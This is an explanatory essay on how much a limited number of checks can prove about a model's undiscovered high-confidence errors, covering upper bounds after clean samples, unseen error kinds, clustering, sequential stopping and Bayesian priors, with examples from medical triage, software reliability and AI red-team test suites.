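# How much a limited search can prove about a model's undiscovered confident errors

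## What are confident errors, and what can be asked about those not found?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a description of symptoms, and returns a label. Most classifiers also return a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability that the label is right. Organisations often let software act alone on high-confidence predictions and have a person review the rest. A language model that gives a confidence with its answer can be treated the same way.

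A *confident error* is a wrong prediction made with confidence above a stated cutoff. If people review only the predictions below the cutoff, nobody checks it. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call such errors "unknown unknowns", as opposed to the "known unknowns" that a model gets wrong at low confidence. In their example, a classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may learn colour and ignore noses and whiskers. If it does, it will label a white dog "cat" with high confidence, because every white animal in its training pictures was a cat.

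Suppose a medical triage classifier, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, makes 600,000 predictions a year with at least 99% confidence, and the hospital can check 3,000 of them, or one in 200. A *check* compares one prediction with the correct answer, and the *oracle* is whoever or whatever supplies that answer. Here the oracle is a physician, but in other settings it could be an expert panel, a measurement or another model. Oracles also make mistakes, which weakens most of the guarantees that checking can provide. Still, 3,000 checks is a lot for this field. In the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, the studies that report under-triage rates (how often a tool's advice was less urgent than the case required) are based on 126, 581 and 877 assessments.

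### Why the model's own confidence does not pick them out

If the 3,000 checks could be drawn from a model's whole output, it would make sense to use them on the predictions with the lowest confidence. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-v3.2, over 12,032 exam questions, gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.554 when it was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. But the cutoff already uses most of this information, because it leaves only predictions with confidence between 0.99 and 1. Within that range, lower confidence may no longer indicate a higher chance of error.

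The usual assumption that accuracy rises with confidence could still hold above the confidence cutoff, so Bansal and Weld (2018) go a little too far in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* when they say it fails by definition for confident errors. Their own search program did better when it started from the classifier's confidence than when it treated all inputs alike. How closely accuracy follows confidence above the cutoff is an empirical question.

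The evidence for language models is discouraging. The usual measure of how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small on-device model that Apple offers developers. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and had an AUROC of 0.47. A classifier that used fifteen features visible to users, such as answer length and hedging, reached 0.55.

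A larger model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to some kinds of error. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked questions that depend on a familiar word to which a document gives a special meaning, and withheld the definition. One contract, for instance, uses "Trademarks" only for a short list of names in an exhibit. On synthetic questions about redefined words, the stated confidence of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.46 at ranking its errors. On invented words and words in their ordinary sense, it scored between 0.60 and 0.72, so the signal is weak in general and absent where a wrong reading comes naturally. These figures cover all the model's answers, not only the confident ones, which should if anything make the ranking easier.

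Asking the model the same question several times helps more. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers per question and got AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79 from the disagreement among them. When they made the system abstain on disagreement, confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%. But Wu and Xiao found that DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated the same mistake in all ten further answers on 93 of the 229 synthetic questions it first got wrong. A better signal makes the set of confident errors smaller, but the errors it cannot detect remain.

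Adjusting the confidence scores afterwards does not improve the ranking either. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that any strictly increasing correction changes the values but not the order of the answers.

### Searching with an oracle

If the score cannot find the errors, someone has to look. Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this into a formal problem. The model is a black box that gives a label and a confidence, and the searcher has neither its internals nor its training data. The search covers the inputs to which the model assigns one critical label with confidence above a cutoff τ, which they set at 0.65. The searcher may query the oracle B times, and each query earns

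u = 1 (if the prediction is wrong) − γ × cost of the query,

where γ sets how much the cost matters. The aim is the largest total over the B queries. Their budget was 20% of the confident predictions, which for the triage classifier would mean 120,000 checks.

They assume that errors clump together, as the white dogs do, and that the features available to the searcher can describe the clumps. If the features can't describe them, no search can do better than picking at random, because finding one error doesn't help locate the next.

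Bansal and Weld accept the set-up and object to the reward. It pays one unit for each error, so the sixth picture of a white dog earns as much as the first sign of an entirely different failure. It is also indifferent to how well the finds mark out the extent of a blind spot, and to whether an error lies among common inputs or freakish ones. A search that chases this reward tends to stay where it first struck lucky. On a set of cat and dog photographs, the first five errors that the best policy of this type returned were mostly tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld's replacement scores the finds as a set:

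U = Σ c(x) × (similarity of x to the nearest error found),

where the sum runs over all the confident inputs x, and c(x) is the model's confidence on x. A second tabby by the cage adds almost nothing, since the first already "covers" its neighbours.

This objection also matters to anyone who must repair a model or decide whether to use it, because they need to know what sorts of failure it has, and a count of errors does not tell them. A *kind of error* is a group of errors that share a cause or pattern, as judged by a stated rule. The rule needs stating because the grouping is partly a choice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies were under-triaged. Grouping these 33 errors by condition gives two kinds, with 28 about an asthma attack and 5 about diabetic ketoacidosis,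 a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Grouping them by the reasoning that led to each answer might give more kinds, or only one.

### Expected errors and an excess over them

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about one in a hundred of the predictions it makes with 99% confidence will be wrong. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette criticize earlier searches for ignoring this. If a search uses a confidence cutoff of 0.65, even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on 35% of its predictions at the cutoff, and finding those errors shows only that the model's confidence is accurate.

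They propose to divide the errors found by the errors that the confidence scores predict:

standardized discovery ratio = errors found ÷ Σ (1 − confidence), summed over the checked predictions.

Suppose the triage classifier assigns exactly 99% confidence to every confident prediction. Physicians who check 3,000 of these predictions should then find about 30 errors, and the full year should contain about 6,000. If they find 30, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 1, and there is no sign of overconfidence. If they find 90, the ratio is 3, and the year's total is probably nearer 18,000, provided they picked the 3,000 at random. A ratio of 1 means the hospital could have planned for the errors, but it does not make the classifier acceptable, because expected errors harm patients as much as unexpected ones.

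Language models commonly make more errors than their confidence implies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks, while on the easiest tasks the models are underconfident. The Apple model is an extreme case. Its average confidence implies an error rate of about 1.2% on factual questions, but 67.9% of its answers were both confident and wrong, more than fifty times that rate.

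The ratio also doesn't show how errors are distributed, because calibration is an average. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a cancer-risk model that gives everyone in a group a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60% of them do have it. But the group might consist of one half in which everyone is ill and another in which 20% are. In the triage example, a perfectly calibrated classifier could spread its 6,000 expected errors thinly over every sort of patient, or it could misjudge 6,000 patients who all have the same unusual presentation and be right about the other 594,000.

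The decomposition that Dey and colleagues use makes the difference exact. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome is the sum of

- noise, which no one could predict from the inputs;
- information that the inputs contain and the score hides, or *grouping loss*;
- miscalibration, the only part that rescaling the score can remove.

For a classifier that always reports 0.99 and is wrong 1% of the time, the total is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the miscalibration is zero. The total is all noise if the errors are scattered unpredictably, and all grouping loss if they all belong to one recognisable presentation. Real models have some of this structure. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested twelve language models on four benchmarks and found regions of overconfidence and underconfidence that can cancel in the overall figures, strongly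 in some model-benchmark pairs and hardly at all in others.

### What a sample of checks can stand for

The *error rate*, p, is the share of confident predictions that are wrong in the *target distribution*, which is the mix of inputs that people will give the model and that a claim is meant to cover. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing the mix it came from. The 33 errors that Ramaswamy and colleagues report in 64 responses give a rate of 52%, but the same system made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. Pooling the two sets gives 17%. None of these is the rate among the people who consult the system. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) also object that the test forced a choice among four letters and ruled out clarifying questions, which is not how patients use a chatbot.

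A *random check* avoids the problem by drawing its input at random from the target distribution. For the hospital, that means giving each of the 600,000 predictions the same chance of inspection. The standard formulas also need *independence*, which means that once the error rate is known, the result of one check must not help predict the result of another. The 64 emergency responses are far from independent. They came from two conditions, each written up with and without test results and then varied in sixteen ways, so they provide much less evidence about emergencies in general than 64 separate cases would.

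Even a perfect random sample can mislead by chance. A *95% upper bound* is a ceiling on p, calculated by a procedure that would set the ceiling below the true value at most 5% of the time if the sampling were repeated many times. If 3,000 random checks find 30 errors, the best estimate of p is 1% and the 95% upper bound is about 1.35%, or some 8,100 errors a year. The 5% limits how often the procedure fails over many repetitions; it is not the probability that this particular ceiling is too low, which also depends on what one believed before the checks.

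In a *guided search*, a person or an algorithm chooses where to look, often based on earlier finds. Such a search may well find more errors on the same budget, but the fraction of its checks that find errors is not an estimate of p. If physicians go straight to the asthma cases and find 300 errors in 3,000 checks, they have not shown that 10% of all confident predictions are wrong.

### Four different questions

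People who ask "how many errors did we miss?" may mean any of four things, and the answer to one can change without the others changing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) drew similar distinctions for software testing by treating a bug hunt as an ecologist's survey of species. It distinguished the total number of species from the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species. It also considered the risk that remains when a tester has found nothing.

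Suppose the triage classifier makes 6,000 confident errors a year, so p is 1%. Physicians have already found one kind, which accounts for 5,400 of these errors. The other 600 belong to 300 undiscovered kinds, with two errors each. The *unseen mass*, the probability that the next random check reveals an error of a kind not yet found, is 600 in 600,000, or 0.1%. If the next check reveals an error, the chance that it is of a new kind is 0.1% divided by 1%, or 10%. If the 600 errors were all of a single kind, the error rate, the unseen mass and the 10% would stay the same, but the number of undiscovered kinds would drop from 300 to 1. If there are still 300 undiscovered kinds but the known kind is repaired, the error rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, and the next error found is certain to be of a new kind.

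| Question | Method that addresses it |
|---|---|
| What share of confident predictions is wrong? | An upper bound from random checks |
| How likely is the next error to be of a new kind? | The Good–Turing estimate, from the number of kinds found exactly once (f1) |
| How many kinds are left? | Chao's lower bound, from the kinds found once (f1) and twice (f2); the overlap between independent searchers |
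| Does any error of a given type exist? | One find proves that it does; a clean sample only limits how common it can be |

Repeated findings can distinguish the two versions of the 600 errors. In 3,000 random checks, the physicians would expect to find about three of the 600. Those three would almost certainly be of different kinds if the errors were spread across 300 small kinds, but they would be the same failure three times if there were only one kind. Searchers who work separately get similar information from how often they find the same things, though it misleads when there is *unequal findability*, meaning that some kinds are much easier than others for every searcher to find.

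The existence question is the hardest to answer by sampling. For one of the kinds with two errors a year, the chance that 3,000 random checks include either error is about 1%, so a clean result is almost no evidence about whether that kind exists. Such a kind may also be a *rare structured error*, which is nearly certain under a specific condition, absent elsewhere, and rare overall only because the condition is rare. For the two patients who meet the condition, the classifier's error rate is 100%. If the hospital can name the condition in advance, it can pull those two records and check both, but it can't do this for conditions nobody has thought to name.

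## If random checks find no error, how high can the error rate be?

Suppose the physicians check a random sample of 3,000 of the triage classifier's 600,000 confident predictions and find no errors. The error rate over the whole year, p, may well be above zero. If p were 1 in 10,000, or 60 errors a year, about three in four such samples would contain no errors.

### The rule of three

One random check comes out right with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all n of them come out right with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has shrunk to 5%:

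(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives the exact bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms instead gives a version that one can do in one's head. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 3,000 checks, the rule gives 0.1% and the exact formula gives 0.0998%, so up to about 600 errors a year may remain. The rule stays close to the exact formula even in small samples. For a sample of 20, it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14% (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

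The same equation also gives the error rate that a search is likely to detect. If p is 0.1%, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This rate, about 3/n for n checks, is the search's *detection threshold*.

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. Some evaluations of AI systems now also report an upper bound when they find no errors. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an upper bound of 13.9% for 0 false alarms in 20 components, and accepts it because it is below the 20% tolerance set in advance.

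The bound is a poor guess at the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, treats it as a worst case and suggests 2/(5n) as a best estimate after a clean sample. For the hospital, that would be 80 errors a year rather than 600. This estimate comes from minimising the largest expected error, and other criteria would give other figures, so I would not rely on the 80. The paper's warning about combining bounds is more useful. A planner who multiplies several worst cases together gets a result far more pessimistic than the 5% suggests.

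### Why the usual margin of error fails

The familiar margin of error for a proportion comes from the normal approximation, with standard error

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the error rate in the sample. When p̂ is zero, so is the standard error, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. They also simulated evaluations with known true accuracies, and found that nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the truth only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions.

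Their title advises against the method below "a few hundred datapoints", but the method can also fail with 3,000 checks. They decline to name a firm cutoff, and rightly, because the method's reliability here depends on the number of errors. If the true rate is 0.05%, the expected number of errors in 3,000 checks is 1.5, and 22% of samples contain none. In all of those samples, the normal interval would put the error rate at exactly zero.

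### When the checks do find errors

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. After x errors in n checks, the upper bound is the rate at which x *or fewer* errors would turn up only 5% of the time. For one error this means solving

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05,

where the first term is the probability of no errors and the second the probability of exactly one. The solution is roughly 4.7/n. After two errors it is roughly 6.3/n, and after ten, 17/n. For the hospital's 3,000 checks, one error raises the bound from 600 errors a year to about 950, two raise it to 1,260 and ten to 3,400. These multiples assume a large n. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, a study of how many nuclear weapons to test, works out the case of 2 failures in 20 and gets 28.3%, where 6.3/n would give 31.5%.

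Statisticians call this method exact because its coverage never falls below the promised level. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on it for that reason. But exact intervals are usually wider than they need to be, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer an approximation called the Wilson interval, whose coverage in their simulations was close to the target. Those simulations averaged over accuracies from 0 to 100%, however, while a search for rare errors involves only accuracies near 100%. After 3,000 clean checks, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.090%. If the true rate is 0.095%, a clean sample occurs 5.8% of the time, so the bound is too low more often than the 5% allowed. The exact bound is the better choice for a guarantee, and after a clean sample it is no higher than the guarantee requires.

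Solving the formulas for the number of checks gives how many are needed to rule out a given error rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the figures for clean samples, for rates down to 1 in 100,000. The last two columns below are rounded.

| Rate to rule out | Errors a year at that rate | Checks if none is wrong | If one is wrong | If two are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
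| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 2,995 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 29,956 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 299,572 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 2,995,731 | 4,740,000 | 6,300,000 |

Lowering the upper bound on the error rate tenfold takes ten times as many checks. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many, because the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6.

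Kaur compared eight suites of test prompts for language models with these figures. The largest has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 would still have a 12% chance of giving none on that suite, and a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely cited suite of 520 prompts. Finding no harmful answers on AdvBench does show that the model's rate on similar prompts is below 0.57%, or 1 in 174. It doesn't show whether those prompts resemble the ones people will send.

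### Small populations

The last rows of the table require an unreasonably large number of checks, given that the hospital has only 600,000 predictions. The formulas so far assume that the sample comes from an infinite population. When the sample is a sizeable part of a fixed population, each check also reduces the number of unchecked predictions that could be wrong.

Suppose physicians at a smaller clinic check 3,000 of its 6,000 confident predictions at random and find no errors. If the 6,000 contain D errors, each has about an even chance of being in the unchecked half, so the probability that all D are there is about (1/2)^D. This is 6.2% for four errors and 3.1% for five, so at 95% confidence, at most four errors remain. The rule of three would give an upper limit of six.

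ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2018), an industrial standard for samples with no defects, gives the same formula but a bound of five. Its procedure raises D until the probability of a clean sample is 5% or less, then uses that D as the bound. Because that value is already excluded, the bound is valid but one higher than necessary.

The four possible errors would all be among the 3,000 predictions that nobody checked, so the bound on the error rate there is 4 in 3,000, or 0.13%, twice the 0.067% bound for the whole population. Darby makes the same point about weapons that tests destroy. If 37 weapons from a stock of 100 are tested and all pass, we can be 90% confident that the original stock had no more than five defective units, and so was at least 95% reliable. But if five of the remaining 63 are defective, those 63 are only about 92% reliable.

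To choose a sample size in advance, one can use an approximation due to Cannon, which *Assessing delimiting strategies to identify the infested zones of quarantine plant pests* applies to surveys of trees. To rule out D errors among N predictions, with a perfect oracle, the number of checks is about

(1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2).

With the correction, the clinic needs about 2,360 checks instead of 2,995 to rule out 6 errors in 6,000. The correction hardly matters for the large hospital, where 3,000 clean checks out of 600,000 allow up to 597 errors instead of 599.

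The correction applies only to claims about the fixed set from which the sample came. For a claim about next year's patients, the ordinary formula applies no matter how many predictions the clinic has already checked, because the population is then the process that produces the predictions.

### Decisions made after seeing the results

Everything above assumes that the hospital sets the number of checks before it sees any results. Suppose instead that it wants to show an error rate below 0.1% and moves along the second row of the table as it finds errors. It stops at 2,995 checks if it has found no errors. If it has found one, it continues to 4,740 and stops if there is still only one. If there are two by then, it continues to 6,290.

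Each of these stopping points, taken alone, gives a valid 95% bound. But a classifier whose true error rate is just above 0.1% now has three chances to pass. It passes at the first with probability 5%, at the second with a further 2.6%, and at the third with a further 1.8%. The chance of a false certificate therefore rises from 5% to 9.4%, and more extensions would raise it further.

The hospital can fix this by planning for a second chance before checking begins. It could split the 5% in half, and accept either 3,688 checks with no error or about 5,570 with one. Passing with no error would then take about 700 more checks than before. More generally, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) state in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a study of tests for dangerous abilities in AI agents, that the combined procedure needs its own calibration if someone chooses the counts or the acceptance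 rule after seeing responses, or if the rule can also certify after a failed test.

Choosing the formula after seeing the count can make the interval less reliable. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end, so its upper limit after a clean sample is 3.7/n. Switching to the one-sided limit of 3/n whenever the count is zero, on the grounds that the rate can't be below zero, can make the interval miss the true rate about 6% of the time rather than the intended 5%. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, dropped a special case of this sort in 2007 and now tells users to choose a one-sided or two-sided interval beforehand.

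The choice of confidence cutoff matters more. An organisation that wants to keep its error rate within a limit may try several cutoffs on its checked predictions and choose one where the observed rate is low enough. It will tend to pick a cutoff where that rate is low partly by chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this practice in 190 evaluations. The chosen cutoff was supposed to exceed the error limit at most 5% of the time, but it did so more often in 147 of the evaluations, and the average frequency was between 29% and 48%. A more cautious rule, which leaves a margin for chance, reduced this to between 1.5% and 2.7%, but meant giving up 51 to 165 decisions per 1,000.

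### Many categories at once

A hospital will probably also want to know the error rates for particular groups of patients. If it divides its 3,000 checks equally among 20 groups, each group gets 150, and finding no errors in a group bounds its error rate at about 2%. Suppose the true rate is just over 2% in every group. Each group then has a 5% chance of showing no errors, so the chance that the hospital reports a false bound for at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep the chance of any false bound below 5%, the hospital can limit each group's chance of a false bound to a twentieth of that, or 0.25%. The bound for a group with no errors found then rises to about 4%.

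The same issue arises with kinds of error. Suppose the physicians keep a list of 20 kinds, and the 3,000 checks turn up some of them but not others. How common could the missing ones be? Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a rule of three for M categories at once:

ln(M/0.05)/n.

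With M = 20 this gives 0.2%, or 1,200 errors a year for each missing kind, where the ordinary rule would give 600. (If the sample contains no errors at all, no correction is needed, because the total is below 0.1% and no kind can exceed the total.)

Colombi and colleagues point out that correcting only for the kinds still missing fails, because the kind to make the claim about is chosen after seeing the data. If 19 of the 20 have turned up, this would set M to 1 and return the bound to 0.1%. But the last kind may be missing only by chance, since one of 20 was likely to be missed. The paper improves on the full correction by replacing M with an effective number of categories that gives little weight to the ones seen often.

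They also prove a limit that matters more for undiscovered errors. If the list of possible kinds is open-ended, no useful bound can hold in every case if it depends only on n and the confidence level. It must also use the pattern of what the sample contained.

### Changing the model

A bound on the error rate applies only to the model that the physicians checked. Similarly, ASTM says that a factory sample supports claims about future items only while the process stays in statistical control.

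The worst version of this mistake is to repair a model and test it again on the same cases. Suppose the first 3,000 checks find 30 errors, and engineers retrain the classifier until it gets all 3,000 right. Those cases are no longer a random sample for testing the new model. A model that had only memorised the 30 corrections would do equally well, so the hospital needs to check a new random sample.

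Old checks can still be useful after an update, though. The hospital can run both versions on the year's records and count the differences without involving physicians. Suppose the old model passed all 3,000 of its checks, and the new one gives a different label, or is newly confident, in 1,200 cases. Any confident error the new model makes outside those 1,200 cases is one the old model also made, so the new model makes at most 600 + 1,200 = 1,800 confident errors on the same records. Physicians could lower that limit by checking the 1,200 cases.

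How much a clean result proves about the same model can also depend on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Evaluators start it ten times from just before each milestone, and it fails all forty times. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, they show this for only up to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared starting points, which the test can't establish.

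### Near-duplicate checks

The formula (1 − p)^n also needs independent checks. Suppose the hospital picks 300 patients at random and checks ten predictions for each. If the classifier misjudges one visit by a patient with an unusual condition, it will probably misjudge the others, so the ten checks are worth fewer than ten. The standard correction divides n by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

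where m is the number of checks in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 3,000 checks count as about 1,580. With ρ = 1, every cluster is all right or all wrong, and they count as 300. The rough upper bounds are 0.19% and 1%, or about 1,140 and 6,000 errors a year.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent checks. The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance, not how it changes the probability of a clean sample. A better method models the clusters directly, for instance by letting error rates vary between patients according to a beta distribution. In the example with ρ = 0.1, that model gives a bound of 0.14%, compared with 0.19% from the effective sample size. For a clean sample, the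 effective sample size generally gives too high a bound, provided that ρ is right.

ρ is hard to estimate because a sample with no errors contains no information about how errors cluster. The value has to come from earlier errors or from judgement. With no basis for either, it is safest to count patients instead of predictions. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustering causes problems even when errors are plentiful. In their small-sample simulations, the usual correction to the standard error still gave intervals that missed the true value too often, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters reached the intended coverage.

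Kaur's published example of this problem is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and found that on four of them it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five per prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses. The card reports that about half the responses to one flagged prompt were harmful, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated, but it doesn't give the counts needed to calculate a rate per response.

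## How much should a clean result change what we believe?

To estimate the probability that the classifier's error rate is above 0.1%, the hospital has to combine the results of its checks with what it had reason to believe beforehand. Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible error rates, and updating it with the results to get a *posterior*. Two people who see the same 3,000 clean checks can reasonably reach different posteriors, and for very low error rates most of the difference comes from their priors.

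### Starting from ignorance

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in 10^9 hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much testing would justify believing that a program meets this requirement.

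They suppose that a program has run for t0 hours without failing, and that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate. Their prior for this rate is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b, and it is worth roughly as much as having already seen a failures in b hours. The probability that the program survives another t hours is then

R(t) = [(b + t0)/(b + t0 + t)]^a.

To represent ignorance, they give every possible failure rate the same weight, which means setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula becomes

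R(t) = t0/(t0 + t),

which is one half when t = t0. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running for another 1,000. For even odds of 10^9 hours, someone with no other knowledge must first watch it run for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years.

The same reasoning applies to checks. If the physicians start by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n clean checks, the probability that the next m predictions are all right is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m). After 3,000 clean checks, there is about an even chance that the next 3,000 predictions are all right. The probability that all 597,000 unchecked predictions are right is 0.5%.

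But equal weights are only one way to express ignorance, and the choice of prior matters most when there are no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compare several priors that statisticians call noninformative. After 167 clean trials, the posterior's 95% upper bound on the failure rate can be anything from 1.8% down to almost zero, depending on the prior. All of these priors also give a 50% chance that the failure rate is above 50%, which nobody believes about a classifier that a hospital is considering using.

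So the physicians need a real prior, and a strong claim requires a very strong one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what someone must believe beforehand to give a program a 50% chance of running 10^6 hours without failure after a clean test of only 10^3 hours. One such prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. It already gives the program a 45.8% chance before any testing, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

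### Longer and faster tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long the tests would take. A system with a 10^-9 probability of failing in a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10^10 hours, so one copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about 340 years without a failure, even with 10,000 copies.

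Fixing bugs during the test doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of improvement to data from six programs and extrapolated it to the point where each program would meet the requirement. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that point would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Tests can run faster than real use, but this helps only if the system handles few inputs in real use. Testing a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days if each run took a tenth of a second. The triage classifier seems to benefit in the same way, since a computer can quickly run it on a million old records. But Butler and Finelli point out that a test also has to establish whether each answer was right, and that is the slow part for the hospital. At five minutes a check, one physician would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, to rule out an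 error rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returns to the question and accepts that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. It adds that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. It also clarifies the argument of their 1993 paper, which works out how much failure-free operation a given claim needs and leaves readers to judge whether that much is feasible. Many readers had misread it as setting a numerical limit on what anyone can claim for software, such as a failure probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand. The 1993 paper mentions 10^-4 as a ceiling in guidelines for the British nuclear industry. Littlewood and Strigini call a universal limit absurd, because what is feasible differs between a reactor trip program of a few lines and an air traffic control network.

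They are just as unhappy with people who used the argument to defend how regulators certify aircraft software, which relies on good practice without a numerical demonstration. The fact that nobody can demonstrate 10^-9 doesn't show that good practice achieves it. A regulator can still approve the system, but should admit that its confidence is limited.

### The evidence in a clean result

Kaur separates the evidence from the prior by asking how far a clean result should move anyone's odds. Take a high error rate p1 and an acceptable one p0. The probability of n clean checks is (1 − p1)^n at the high rate and (1 − p0)^n at the acceptable one. Seeing them therefore multiplies the odds on the high rate by the likelihood ratio

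Λ = [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n.

A clean result is almost no evidence if Λ is close to 1, and strongly favours the acceptable rate if Λ is close to 0. The table applies this to the hospital, with p0 set at half of p1 and the two rates treated as equally likely beforehand. The last column comes from Kaur.

| High rate, p1 | Λ after 3,000 clean checks | Probability of the high rate, starting from 50% | Clean checks needed for Λ = 0.01 |
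|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000003 | under 0.001% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 18% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.86 | 46% | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.985 | 49.6% | 921,028 |

The target for Λ depends on the stakes and the prior odds. If using an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, then using it is justified when Λ is at most 1/(L × O). The table's target of 0.01 applies when the prior odds are even (O = 1) and L is 100.

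An observed error is evidence too, and one might expect it always to outweigh a clean sheet. Kaur shows that it doesn't. Exactly one error in n checks multiplies the odds by

(p1/p0) × [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^(n−1).

With r standing for p0/p1, the clean sheet and the single error are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when p1 is about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

For r = 0.5, a clean result and a single error are equally strong evidence when p1 is 0.133% with AdvBench's 520 prompts, or 0.023% with the hospital's 3,000 checks, which is about 140 errors a year at the hospital. At higher rates the clean result is stronger evidence, because errors were likely and finding none is surprising. At lower rates the single error is stronger, and its advantage grows quickly as the rate falls. With 520 prompts and p1 at 0.001%, Kaur finds that a single error carries 266 times as much evidence as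 a clean result, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

At twice the crossing rate, finding one error favours neither rate, and above that it favours the lower one. If the hospital is deciding whether the error rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, it expects three errors in 3,000 checks at the higher rate and 1.5 at the lower. Finding only one multiplies the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by 0.45.

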